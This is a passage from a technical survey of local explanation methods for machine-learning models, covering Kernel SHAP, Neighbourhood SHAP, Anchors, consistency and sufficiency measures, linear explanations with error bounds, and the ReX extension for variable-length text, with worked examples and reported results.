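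LIME's weights fall steadily as more components are switched off, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric. With 20 features, a coalition that keeps 19 of the instance's values and one that keeps only a single value both have a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. An input that shares a single value with the instance therefore counts as much as one that differs from it in a single value. The weights also don't depend on how much a value differs from the instance's. If the instance has a temperature of 20 degrees, a background value of 21 counts as "absent" just as −5 does.

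In practice, Kernel SHAP also fits the regression to only a sample of coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that v(∅) and v(N) are enough to satisfy the constraint on the total. The scores therefore add up exactly even when the sample is too small to estimate any of them well. Covert and Lee explained one census-income prediction 250 times and found that almost all of the error was random variation between runs.

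The background sample also adds noise. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 background records, the score for the hour of the day was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Kernel SHAP's official software warns users who supply more than 100 background records.

### A model with two branches

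Even exact scores can credit a feature that has no influence on the prediction. Suppose the target model returns X1 when Z is at most 0, and X3 when Z is above 0. The three features are independent, X1 and X3 have a mean of zero, and Z is equally likely to fall on either side of 0. The instance has X1 = 1, X3 = 1 and Z = −1, so the prediction is 1, which comes entirely from X1 and would be the same for any value of X3.

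| Known features | v(S) | How the value arises | Surrogate g(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | both branches average 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0.5 | half the time the output is X1 = 1 | 0.75 |
| X3 | 0.5 | half the time the output is X3 = 1 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0 | the output is X1, which averages 0 | 0 |
| X1, X3 | 1 | both branches give 1 | 1 |
| X1, Z | 1 | the output is X1 = 1 | 0.75 |
| X3, Z | 0 | the output is X1, which averages 0 | 0.25 |
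| X1, X3, Z | 1 | the prediction itself | 1 |

X3 contributes 0.5 if it is added before Z and nothing if it is added after. It comes before Z in half of all orders, so its score is 0.25. X1 contributes 0.5 before Z and 1 after, which averages to 0.75. Z contributes 0.5 when added to X1 alone, -0.5 when added to X3 alone, and 0 otherwise, so its score is 0. The scores sum to 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 1, exactly the prediction minus the average. They assign a quarter of this total to X3, which plays no part in this prediction, and nothing to Z, which selects the branch.

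Other values of X3 make the problem worse. For any instance with Z at most 0, the scores are 0.75 · X1 for X1, 0.25 · X3 for X3 and 0.25 · (X1 − X3) for Z. If X3 were 5, the prediction would still be 1, but the scores would be 0.75 for X1, 1.25 for X3 and −1 for Z. X3 would have the largest score, even though it is the only feature that could take any value without changing the output.

The zero score for Z is partly defensible, because flipping Z alone would not change a prediction for which X1 and X3 are equal. But it is also an average in which large effects cancel out. Merrick and Taly prove that scores computed against a population are the average of the scores computed against each of its members. Against a member on the other branch, with values r₁ and r₃ for X1 and X3, the score for Z is (r₁ − r₃)/2, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative but averages to zero. Similarly,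 for the bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals but the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

The scores are also a poor guide to the model's output on other inputs. Both X1 and X3 are one unit above their means here, so a reader might treat the scores as coefficients and predict 0.75 · X1 + 0.25 · X3. If X1 and X3 are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this formula comes within 0.1 of the target model on 24% of inputs. The formula X1, which describes only the instance's own branch, does so on 55%.

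### The general result for piecewise linear models

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, found this leak in a model that uses a different weighted sum of features in each of two branches. A feature that belongs only to the inactive branch scores

φ_i = K · a_i · (x_i − E[X_i])

where a_i is its coefficient in that branch. K is half the probability of the inactive branch, because the feature arrives before the one that selects the branch in half of all orders. In the example above, K is 0.25. The distance to the boundary between the branches does not enter the formula, so an instance with Z = −0.001 and one with Z = −1,000 receive the same score for X3.

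In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel extend the result to any number of branches. Their theorem assumes independent features and an input space divided into m boxes, where box k restricts each feature i to an interval A_i,k. Inside box k, the target model is a linear function with coefficients a_i,k and a constant b_k. The Shapley value of feature l is a sum over all m boxes, φ_l = Σ φ_l^k, in which box k contributes

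φ_l^k = (1[x_l ∈ A_l,k] / P(X_l ∈ A_l,k) − 1) · Σ w(S) v_k(S)
  + a_l,k · (x_l − E[X_l | X_l ∈ A_l,k]) · Σ w(S) q_k(S)

The inner sums run over coalitions S that do not contain l, and w(S) is the Shapley weight defined earlier. The value v_k(S) is box k's share of the average output once the features in S are known. The factor q_k(S) is zero if the instance's value for l or for any feature in S lies outside the box. Otherwise, q_k(S) is the probability that the remaining features fall inside the box.

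The first line credits a feature for helping to define the box, and is zero if the box does not restrict that feature. The second credits the feature for its coefficient inside the box. Only one box contains the instance, but the others also contribute when no known feature rules them out. In the two-branch example, the box with Z above 0 contributes to the score for X3 in every coalition that lacks Z. A feature can therefore receive a score even if it has no coefficient in the instance's box and no box restricts it.

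Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores everywhere scores zero when the explainer draws missing values independently of the known ones. The theorem applies directly to decision trees, whose output is constant in each box, so only the first line of the formula remains. Amoukou and Brunel also present it as relevant to neural networks with piecewise linear activations. Their linear regions usually have slanted sides, so the formula does not carry over unchanged, although averaging over unknown features still mixes regions.

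Amoukou and Brunel's simulations show a larger failure than the theorem predicts. The simulated model adds two features in one branch and a different two in the other, all spread evenly between −1 and 1. Excluding the feature that selects the branch, SHAP's two top-ranked features included only 41% of the active features. Exact scores would be 0.75 times the value of an active feature and 0.25 times the value of an inactive one. Ranking by those scores should identify about 80% of the active features, so the leak of credit to inactive features probably does not fully explain the 41%. Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, scores features over a region instead of at a point.

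### How much a correct total proves

In all of these cases the scores still add up. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, explain why this is weak evidence that they are right. Their setting is image classification, where the reference is the model's output on a black picture b. Given any set of scores with a non-zero total, multiplying each one by

[f(x) − f(b)] / (sum of the scores)

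makes them satisfy additive completeness. This works even for a flat map that gives every pixel the same score, which explains nothing. In the two-branch example, one third for each feature adds up to 1, and so does giving all of the credit to X3. Additive completeness is one equation for d scores, so d − 1 of them can take any value.

Haddad and colleagues instead look for scores that add up within many parts of the picture. They black out random patches and measure the response, which is the model's output on the masked picture minus its output on a black one. The completeness gap is the difference between this response and the total score of the visible pixels. Their method, SLOC, adjusts the scores to make the squared gaps small across many masks. In their illustration, the response to a picture of an owl is 0.8, both unmasked and under three different masks. If no score is negative and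 every gap is zero, the entire score must lie in the strip visible under all three masks, which contains the owl. "Local" here refers to parts of one image, so a small gap does not show that the scores hold for any similar image.

Usually no set of scores reduces every gap to zero, as Haddad and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-branch model, for example, matching v for X1 alone and for Z alone requires scores of 0.5 and 0, but the two features together have a value of 1. Kernel SHAP's regression also minimises squared gaps over many coalitions, but it uses different weights and replaces the black picture with a population. Its constraints guarantee an exact match only for the empty and full coalitions, and its surrogate misses v by 0.25 on four of the six partial coalitions in the table. The scores' information about individual features comes from these partial coalitions, where the fit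 is imperfect, and the exact total does not show how good that fit is.

### Comparison with the average as a question in its own right

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the score for X3 is not an error. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" On this reading, X3 belongs in the answer in the two-branch example, because the average includes inputs on the other branch, where X3 determines the output, and the instance has an above-average X3.

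This question is reasonable because a lender may want to know why an applicant's predicted risk is above average. The comparison has to include applicants whom the model treats differently. But according to the same article, there may be no input whose output is the average. If a model outputs only 0 or 1 and its average output is 0.3, the explanation compares the applicant with an output that no applicant receives.

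Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference. For a student who received a B+, they suggest a comparison with work graded A−, not with all submissions. They also explain a model's prediction that a rejected loan applicant had a default risk of 0.28. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 when they compared the applicant with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they used only accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. A reader who saw only the scores from the comparison with all applicants would have concluded that income was irrelevant.

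*Do not explain without context* (2021) makes a similar case with credit data, contrasting the whole population with customers who repaid and customers who defaulted. The reply therefore succeeds, because scores with a population-wide reference correctly explain a difference from the average. For the same reason, however, they do not describe how the target model behaves around the instance. Describing that local behaviour requires a different reference.

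### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, supply one. Their Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the Shapley formula but gives more weight to background records that resemble the instance. If r is the original background distribution, the new one is

n(x* | x) ∝ exp(−D(x, x*)² / σ²) · r(x*)

where D is a distance measured on the features that are missing from the coalition, and σ is a bandwidth. To estimate v(S), the explainer takes a weighted average of the target model's outputs instead of a plain one. Changing σ changes only the weights, so the same queries serve for every bandwidth.

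The motivating example for Neighbourhood SHAP is a target model that returns 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, with both features normally distributed. At x₂ = 2, the output is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise. One would expect x₁ to matter most near zero, where a small change can flip the result. However, its exact Shapley value is 3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative one. With Neighbourhood SHAP and σ = 1, the score falls from 3.54 at x₁ = 0.25 to 1.14 at x₁ = 1 and 0.10 at x₁ = 2.

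The same example shows a weakness of fitting a straight line near the instance. When x₁ lies between −0.4 and 0, x₂ lowers the output on the instance's side of the boundary, but a local linear surrogate gives x₂ a clearly positive score because its samples include points from the other side.

As σ grows without limit, Neighbourhood SHAP becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. As σ tends to zero, every score tends to zero, because the references become indistinguishable from the instance and there is no difference left to explain. LIME's explanations also become empty at small widths, though for another reason, its lack of nearby samples. Between the two limits, the scores remain additively complete, but for a different total:

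φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E_n[f(X*)]

where E_n is the average over the neighbourhood. Scores at different bandwidths therefore divide up different quantities, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues advise rescaling them before any comparison.

In the two-branch example, suppose all three features have a standard normal distribution. With σ = 1, X1's score falls from 0.75 to 0.313 and X3's from 0.25 to 0.021, while Z's stays at 0. X3's share of the total drops from 25% to 6%, so most of the leak is gone. But the total also drops, from 1 to one third, because the neighbourhood's average output is two thirds.

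On real data, the local and global scores can have opposite signs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of daily bicycle rentals on a hot day, with a scaled temperature of 0.82 against a median of 0.50. Kernel SHAP gave temperature a positive score, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one at small bandwidths. Temperature and rentals had a correlation of 0.47 across all the data, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. A correlation so close to zero is better evidence that the positive effect disappears than that it reverses. In the Boston housing data, they explained the price of a home where the share of lower-status residents was 18.76%. This share had a correlation of −0.76 with house prices overall, but 0.15 among homes within one percentage point of that value. Its score also changed from negative to positive.

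Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested the surrogates as predictors, using a boosted-tree model and averaging over 400 runs. Small bandwidths gave significantly lower error than large ones close to the instance. The advantage was greater on data with few features. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring distance when there are many features.

A narrower reference can also make the scores harder to manipulate. Kernel SHAP's queries combine some values from the instance with others from a background record, and these hybrids may not resemble any real input. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on real records and hybrids. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built one for the Compas data on criminal defendants. It predicted reoffending from race alone when a record looked real and from an unrelated column otherwise. Averaged over ten people,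 the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5, and race received a larger share of the credit than under Kernel SHAP. Ten people is a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because hybrids of similar records look more like real ones.

Results on images were less decisive. The researchers explained a handwritten-digit classifier's outputs for pictures of an 8, using 100 pictures of 3s and 8s as the background. The neighbourhood version concentrated its scores near the pen strokes. Editing the pictures according to those scores moved the network's output towards a 3 slightly more than using the standard version's scores did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

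Neighbourhood SHAP also brings back the bandwidth parameter, σ, that Kernel SHAP had removed. Small bandwidths make the scores more variable where data are sparse, and the Euclidean distance used in the experiments can mislead when there are many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing σ so that the closest 25% of records carry no more than 75% of the weight, or plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths. The plot shows where a score changes sign as the reference widens, but not which other inputs would receive the same explanation.

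## Anchors and rules that state where they apply

LIME and Kernel SHAP return scores without stating which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give an example from sentiment analysis. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the sentence "This movie is not bad." A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would misjudge how the target model treats it. Their explainer, Anchors, instead returns a rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. A reader can check whether the rule covers a given sentence, and it gives no prediction for sentences without both words.

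### How Anchors finds a rule

A rule A, whose conditions all hold for the instance, is an anchor if its precision under the perturbation distribution, prec(A), reaches a threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Many rules may pass, so Anchors looks for the one with the highest coverage, cov(A), under the same distribution. Because the explainer can only estimate precision from samples, the full problem is

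maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ, set to 0.05, is the tolerated chance that the rule falls short of the threshold.

The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everything. In each round, the explainer extends the current rules by one condition, estimates the precision of the new rules, and keeps the best ten. To limit queries, it concentrates its sampling on the leading candidates and their closest rivals until their confidence intervals are far enough apart. When the lower confidence bound on a rule's precision exceeds τ, the rule is a valid anchor. The explainer records it if its coverage is the highest so far, and drops any candidate with lower coverage, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. The search always ends, since a rule that lists every feature of the instance is perfectly precise.

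This procedure controls precision but not length or coverage. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who propose an alternative explainer, point out that the rule is not guaranteed to be short or to have close to the widest possible coverage. It may even contain conditions that don't affect the model's output and needlessly exclude inputs. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors on text, reports that the default software included the word "indie" in four anchors for a model that ignores the word.

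The search also takes a long time when the model is slow to query. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for sentiment predictions by the language model Llama 3 8B. Their faster version starts from rules found for similar inputs and takes 59 seconds, but its rules are longer (5.4 words instead of 4.3) and have lower average coverage (0.09 instead of 0.10).

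### Precision, coverage and the perturbation distribution

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has an income of at least $65,000 and either a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30% or a credit history of at least ten years. The model approves a loan for one applicant who has the income and the low debt ratio but a short credit history.

The table gives the coverage and precision of three rules under three perturbation distributions. The three features vary independently in each distribution. In population A, half of the applicants have the income, half the low debt ratio and half the long history. In population B, which is older and richer, the shares are 80%, 60% and 90%. The last column uses altered copies of this application, which keep each of its three values with probability 0.9.

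| Rule | Population A: coverage / precision | Population B: coverage / precision | Altered copies: coverage / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 100% / 37.5% | 100% / 76.8% | 100% / 81.9% |
| high income | 50% / 75% | 80% / 96% | 90% / 91% |
| high income and low debt | 25% / 100% | 48% / 100% | 81% / 100% |

In population A, each condition halves the coverage and raises the precision, and at a precision threshold of 0.95 the best rule has both conditions. In population B, the model and the applicant are the same, but income alone is precise enough, so the best rule has only that condition. Applied in population A, this shorter rule would be wrong about one in four high-income applicants.

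A coverage figure can mislead, as the last column shows. The two-condition rule covers 81% of the altered copies but only 25% of population A. High coverage may mean only that the altered copies stayed close to the instance. The coverage of 0.10 that Yu and colleagues report for Llama is likewise measured on altered copies of each review, not on other people's reviews.

A rule's precision usually rises as the search adds conditions, because the search keeps the most precise candidates. It does not rise with every added condition, although Yu and colleagues describe it that way. In population A, adding "credit history under ten years" to the income rule lowers its precision from 75% to 50%.

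Accepting slightly lower precision can make a rule much shorter. In an invented loan example from Koriche and colleagues, a rule needs six conditions to guarantee approval, including citizenship and length of employment. A rule that uses only income and debt ratio is wrong for 2% of the applicants who meet it.

Anchors uses a different perturbation distribution for each type of data. For tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from real records. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. Its text rules can only require that certain words be present; ReX later added conditions on word positions. For images, it keeps some superpixels and covers the rest with a different picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call this image distribution "quite unrealistic". In some of the composites that their classifier confidently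 labelled "beagle", the dog was underwater or in the sky. *GANchors* (2019) objects that such composites do not represent the images the model was trained for, and generates more realistic images instead. A precision of 95% on composites may not hold for ordinary photographs.

### How people applied LIME and Anchors to new inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME and Anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets and three types of model. The average anchor had a precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on test data but covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of it. A simulated user who applied LIME's surrogate to every test instance was right 66% to 81% of the time. When this user applied LIME only above a confidence cut-off chosen to match the precision of anchors, LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine cases and Anchors in four. But the researchers had to choose that cut-off using the test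 answers, which a real user could not do.

The user study of LIME and Anchors had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tabular data, one with the Adult census data and the other with records of people released from prison, for whom the model predicted rearrest. Participants looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. They predicted the model's output on ten random test instances before the first explanation and after each explanation. Anyone who saw LIME on one dataset saw Anchors on the other. Two further tasks used a model that answers questions about a picture, with 20 questions before and after the explanations. LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

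The researchers told participants to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". This let them measure coverage and precision from participants' answers, as Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed in 2016. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of instances that participants answered, followed by the percentage of those answers that were correct.

| Explanations seen | Adult | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
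|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.6 / 54.8 | 63.5 / 83.1 | 39.8 / 61.5 | 30.8 / 68.4 |
| one from LIME | 89.2 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 98.1 | 71.5 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 76.3 |
| one anchor | 43.1 / 100.0 | 24.6 / 97.8 | 31.9 / 93.0 | 27.3 / 98.9 |
| two from LIME | 78.5 / 89.9 | 63.1 / 72.9 | – | – |
| two anchors | 62.3 / 87.4 | 45.4 / 95.8 | – | – |

After seeing one LIME explanation on the Adult data, people answered nine times out of ten, and almost a third of those answers were wrong. They answered less than half the time after seeing one anchor, but made no mistakes. On the first picture, LIME raised the share of questions people answered from 40% to 72%, while their precision fell slightly below what it was with no explanation. These results are direct evidence that people apply a local explanation to inputs it does not fit.

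One LIME explanation matched one anchor for precision on the rearrest data, and two led to slightly higher precision than two anchors on the Adult data. In all six comparisons, people made more correct predictions in total with LIME than with anchors, but also more wrong ones. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives roughly 61% correct and 28% wrong on the Adult data after one LIME explanation, against 43% correct and none wrong after one anchor. After two explanations on the same data, the numbers of wrong predictions were almost equal. Anchors helped mostly by letting people know when to abstain, which matters more where a wrong answer does serious harm.

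Anchors were also quicker to use. On the Adult data, participants took an average of 13 seconds to make a prediction after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors. The sample was small, and all the participants already knew what a model and a prediction are.

Participants answered more often than the rules alone justified. After seeing one anchor, they answered 43% of the Adult instances, but the average anchor in the simulations covered 8% to 11% of that dataset. The anchors in the study may have been unusually broad, or participants may also have relied on the ten predictions they had seen.

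### When a rule becomes too narrow

The fixed precision threshold partly explains the low coverage figures. Where the target model's output changes readily, a rule has to fix many features before the prediction is stable. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person in the Adult data for whom the model predicted a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this record of twelve features has nine conditions, including ones on age, race, sex, occupation and country. The reader learns little from it except that the case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful for such cases, but warn that readers may still overgeneralise from it. Rare classes can also produce long rules, and anchors can be uninformative on deep decision trees.

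Showing several anchors recovers some of the lost coverage. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, one anchor covered 4.8% of test instances on average, but ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. Two anchors with different predictions may then apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, but if it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

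### Consistency and sufficiency

Anchors estimates a rule's precision on the perturbation distribution, but a user wants to know how the rule does on the inputs met in practice. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for this purpose, both under an evaluation distribution μ that represents those inputs.

Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction. If e(x) is the explanation given for x, then

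m_c(x) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), for x′ drawn from μ among inputs with e(x′) = e(x)

Sufficiency covers every input to which the explanation applies, including those for which the explainer would return a different one:

m_s(x) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), for x′ drawn from μ among inputs to which e(x) applies

Suppose an image classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the other images with that explanation. Sufficiency concerns all images that contain a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". For an anchor, sufficiency is precision measured under μ.

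One record from the Adult data shows how the two measures differ. The target model, a set of boosted trees, predicted an income of at most $50,000 for that record. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on this prediction with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | education level at most 9 | education level at most 9, no capital gain, census weight at most 116,736 |
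| Test records that meet the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, same prediction | 7,049 (94.8%) | 1,655 (97.9%) |
| Test records given this rule as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, same prediction | 2,364 (100%) | 53 (100%) |

Both rules are perfectly consistent, but neither is perfectly sufficient. The shorter rule also applies to 389 records with the opposite prediction, all of which the explainer gave different explanations. A person who has only the rule cannot know this, so sufficiency better measures whether the rule is safe to apply to a new case. The stricter threshold raised sufficiency by three percentage points but covered 77% fewer records. It also added a condition on the census weight, which is the number of people the record represents in the survey and doesn't describe the person's own circumstances.

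Sufficiency has no clear meaning for feature scores, because it is unclear when the scores for one input apply to another. Consistency does have a clear meaning, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Their proof uses additive completeness, by which two inputs with the same scores have the same sum and therefore the same prediction. This consistency is weak in practice, since two inputs rarely have exactly the same scores. A reader can recover the prediction from the explanation, but cannot predict anything about an input that has not been explained.

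A very narrow rule may be precise, but it is also hard to check because few real cases exist to test it on. The researchers' estimator compares inputs that share an explanation, and assigns zero when it finds no second input. They tested it on film reviews with an explainer that highlights every word. That explainer's true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, because only an identical review could match, but the estimates were 0. On the same 1,000-review samples, Anchors scored 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency. An explainer that always picks the first word scored lower (0.37 and 0.48), and one that uses the model's own largest coefficient scored higher (0.69 and 0.71). The ranking is informative, but the absolute values for Anchors are probably too low, because the estimator also assigns zero to any anchor that no second review shares.

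Both measures depend on μ. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into one group in which about 90% of people earned at most $50,000 and another that was almost evenly split between the two income levels. Of the four explainers, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934), and SHAP with rounded scores had the highest in the second (0.885).

### Linear explanations that match the prediction

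A rule gives the conditions that are enough for a prediction, but not how much each one contributed or in which direction. It also requires a definition of "the same prediction", which suits categories better than numbers. Koriche and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a short weighted sum that still applies to a definite set of inputs.

They code each of d features as +1 if a condition holds and −1 if it does not, and scale the target model's output to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w that meets two constraints. At most k weights are non-zero, and the weighted sum equals the prediction exactly:

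w · x = f(x)

Their example is a customer with a loan rate of 8%. The weight is −0.03 for a debt ratio of at most 30%, which the customer has (+1), and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years, which the customer lacks (−1). Multiplying each weight by +1 or −1 gives contributions of −0.03 and +0.11, so the low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and the short history raised it by 11. The contributions add up to the rate of 0.08, which is additive completeness with a reference value of zero. Kernel SHAP scores also add up, but the method normally gives every feature a score, and if only the largest few are kept, they no longer add up to the total.

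The explanation applies to every input z with the same weighted sum as x, w · z = w · x. The corresponding rule would require z to match x on S, the set of features with non-zero weights. Any input that matches x on S has the same weighted sum, because the other features add nothing to it. The explanation therefore applies to every input that the rule covers.

The linear explanation can also cover inputs that the rule does not, if changes in two features cancel out. For x = (+1, −1, +1) and w = (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum is 0. The rule fixes the first two features and covers two of the eight possible inputs. The inputs that start with (−1, +1) also have a sum of 0, so the linear explanation covers four of the eight. In a loan setting, the linear explanation would put an applicant with low debt and a short history in the same group as one with high debt and a long history.

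The linear explanation covers more cases than the rule only when weights cancel exactly. In the loan-rate example, the two weights can produce four different sums (0.14, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.14), so the linear explanation covers the same cases as the rule. Weights fitted to samples will seldom cancel exactly unless someone rounds them. Koriche and colleagues measure the errors on these sets but not the size of the sets, so it remains unclear how much coverage the method adds in practice.

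### The bound on the error

The error that matters to a user is how much the target model's output varies within the set. Koriche and colleagues call it the relevance error:

R(w) = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w · z = w · x]

For a classifier with outputs of −1 and +1, each disagreement counts as 1, so R is one minus the precision. Finding the weights that minimise R is intractable for neural networks, because the explainer has to choose the features and also count predictions over exponentially many inputs. The researchers minimise the fidelity error instead, which is easy to estimate by sampling:

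F(w) = E[¼(w · z − f(z))²]

Both averages use a perturbation distribution in which each feature independently keeps the instance's value with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σ)). A larger σ makes the explanation more local, whereas a larger width in LIME makes it less local. At σ = 0, every combination of features is equally likely.

The link between the two errors takes three steps. Inside the set, w · z equals w · x, which equals f(x), so the surrogate's error there is the same as the relevance error. The set's contribution to the overall fidelity error cannot exceed the whole, so R is at most F divided by the probability of the set. That probability is at least the chance that z matches x on all k chosen features, which is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). Therefore

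R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w)

The first step of the proof requires the constraint w · x = f(x), so the bound does not apply to LIME. The factor is one divided by the coverage of a rule with k conditions. The table shows the factor's value for k = 5 and the largest fidelity error that would guarantee a precision of 95%.

| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Coverage of a five-condition rule | Factor | Fidelity error needed for 95% precision |
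|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 32 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 27% | 20.9% | 4.79 | 0.0104 |
| 1.75 | 15% | 44.9% | 2.23 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 5% | 78.4% | 1.27 | 0.0392 |

### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues tested two versions of their method, an exact solver and a faster approximate one, on neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets. They explained ten instances per dataset, for a total of 160 explanations, each with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. They compared both versions with LIME and MAPLE, an explainer that weights samples by how often a random forest puts them in the same leaf as the instance.

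LIME's surrogate failed to reproduce the target model's prediction for the instance being explained in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, which is half the distance between the two labels. MAPLE failed to reproduce the prediction in 84% of cases and also exceeded the limit of five features, using almost 600 on average for one dataset.

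LIME often had the lower fidelity error, because it did not have to match the prediction. On Nomao its error was 0.190, against 0.227 for the exact solver. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On Nomao it was 0.405 against 0.225, so inputs in LIME's set shared the instance's label 59.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the exact solver. On a credit approval dataset the figures were 95.7% and 99.3%. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, LIME with 100,000 samples still had a higher relevance error than either of their methods with 100.

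The test somewhat favours the new method, since a LIME explanation doesn't imply anything about inputs with the same weighted sum. But if no weights cancel, the set of such inputs depends only on which features the explainer selected. In that case, LIME's higher error means its five features determined the prediction less well, which is a fair criticism of a list of important features.

### Reach and guarantee as locality is relaxed

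In theory, a user could set σ to 0 and obtain an explanation with a guarantee over the whole input space. The factor would then be 32 instead of 2.23, which makes the guarantee about 14 times looser. A fidelity error of 0.02 would guarantee a precision of 95.5% at σ = 1.75 but only 36% at σ = 0.

The measured errors grew much less than the bound. When Koriche and colleagues lowered σ from 1.75 to 0, the relevance error roughly tripled on the Adult data and rose by a factor of 1.7 on two regression datasets, but showed no such trend on Compas. At σ = 1, where the bound allows a relevance error up to 4.79 times the fidelity error, the ratio never exceeded 1.95 for their methods.

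The explanations are therefore more precise than guaranteed, but the guarantees are weak. The exact solver's average fidelity error on the eight classification datasets was between 0.106 and 0.227. Multiplying even the lowest error by 4.79 gives a guaranteed precision of only 49%, while the actual precision ranged from 77.5% to 99.3%. A user who wants assurance about a classifier would do better to sample inputs from the set and measure the precision directly, as Anchors does.

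The wider reach is also partly artificial. The researchers split each numerical feature into four bins and coded each bin as a separate condition, although a real value falls into exactly one. Their distribution changes the conditions independently. The California housing data has eight numerical features, so at σ = 0 only one sample in 65,536 has exactly one bin switched on for every feature. At σ = 1.75 the share is only about 1.2%. Most of the inputs the guarantee is based on therefore could not exist, and relaxing locality increases their share. Burger found the same problem with noise added to census records.

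Koriche and colleagues left Anchors out of their experiments because it returns a rule instead of a weighted sum, so no direct comparison of the two methods exists. Their explanations contain more information than a rule because the weights show the size and direction of each feature's effect. But applying them to a new case requires adding up the weights, and many participants in the 2018 user study said anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights. A plain rule on the same features covers exactly the same inputs unless some of the weights cancel.

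## ReX and inputs of different lengths

Anchors, LIME and Kernel SHAP describe a sentence or other sequence by what stands at each position, and they query the target model on altered copies with the same number of positions. Strictly read, the resulting explanation covers only inputs of the same length as the instance. Liu and Zhang found that all three methods can leave this limit unstated, including Anchors, even though its rules list their conditions. ReX is their attempt to remove the limit without designing a new explainer.

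### The fixed-length assumption

In Liu and Zhang's notation, an ordinary predicate for position i is

p_i(z) = 1 if z_i ∈ ran(x, i), and 0 otherwise

where x is the instance, z is any other input, and ran(x, i) is the set of values that count as a match for the instance's i-th value. For text, this set contains only the word itself. The position is part of the predicate, so an extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word and makes most of the predicates false. The perturbation distribution has the same restriction, because it changes the values in a sequence but not how many there are.

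Liu and Zhang illustrate the consequence with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, that labels sentences as positive or negative. It labels "He never fails in any exam" positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative. Anchors explains both predictions with the same rule, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails". Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency measure, described earlier, penalises this because the two inputs have the same explanation but different predictions.

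The two rules conflict only because their printed form omits the word positions. In full, the first rule requires "never" as word 2 and "fails" as word 3, while the second requires them as words 2 and 8. Including the positions removes the contradiction but makes each rule apply to fewer sentences. The table applies three readings of the first rule to new sentences.

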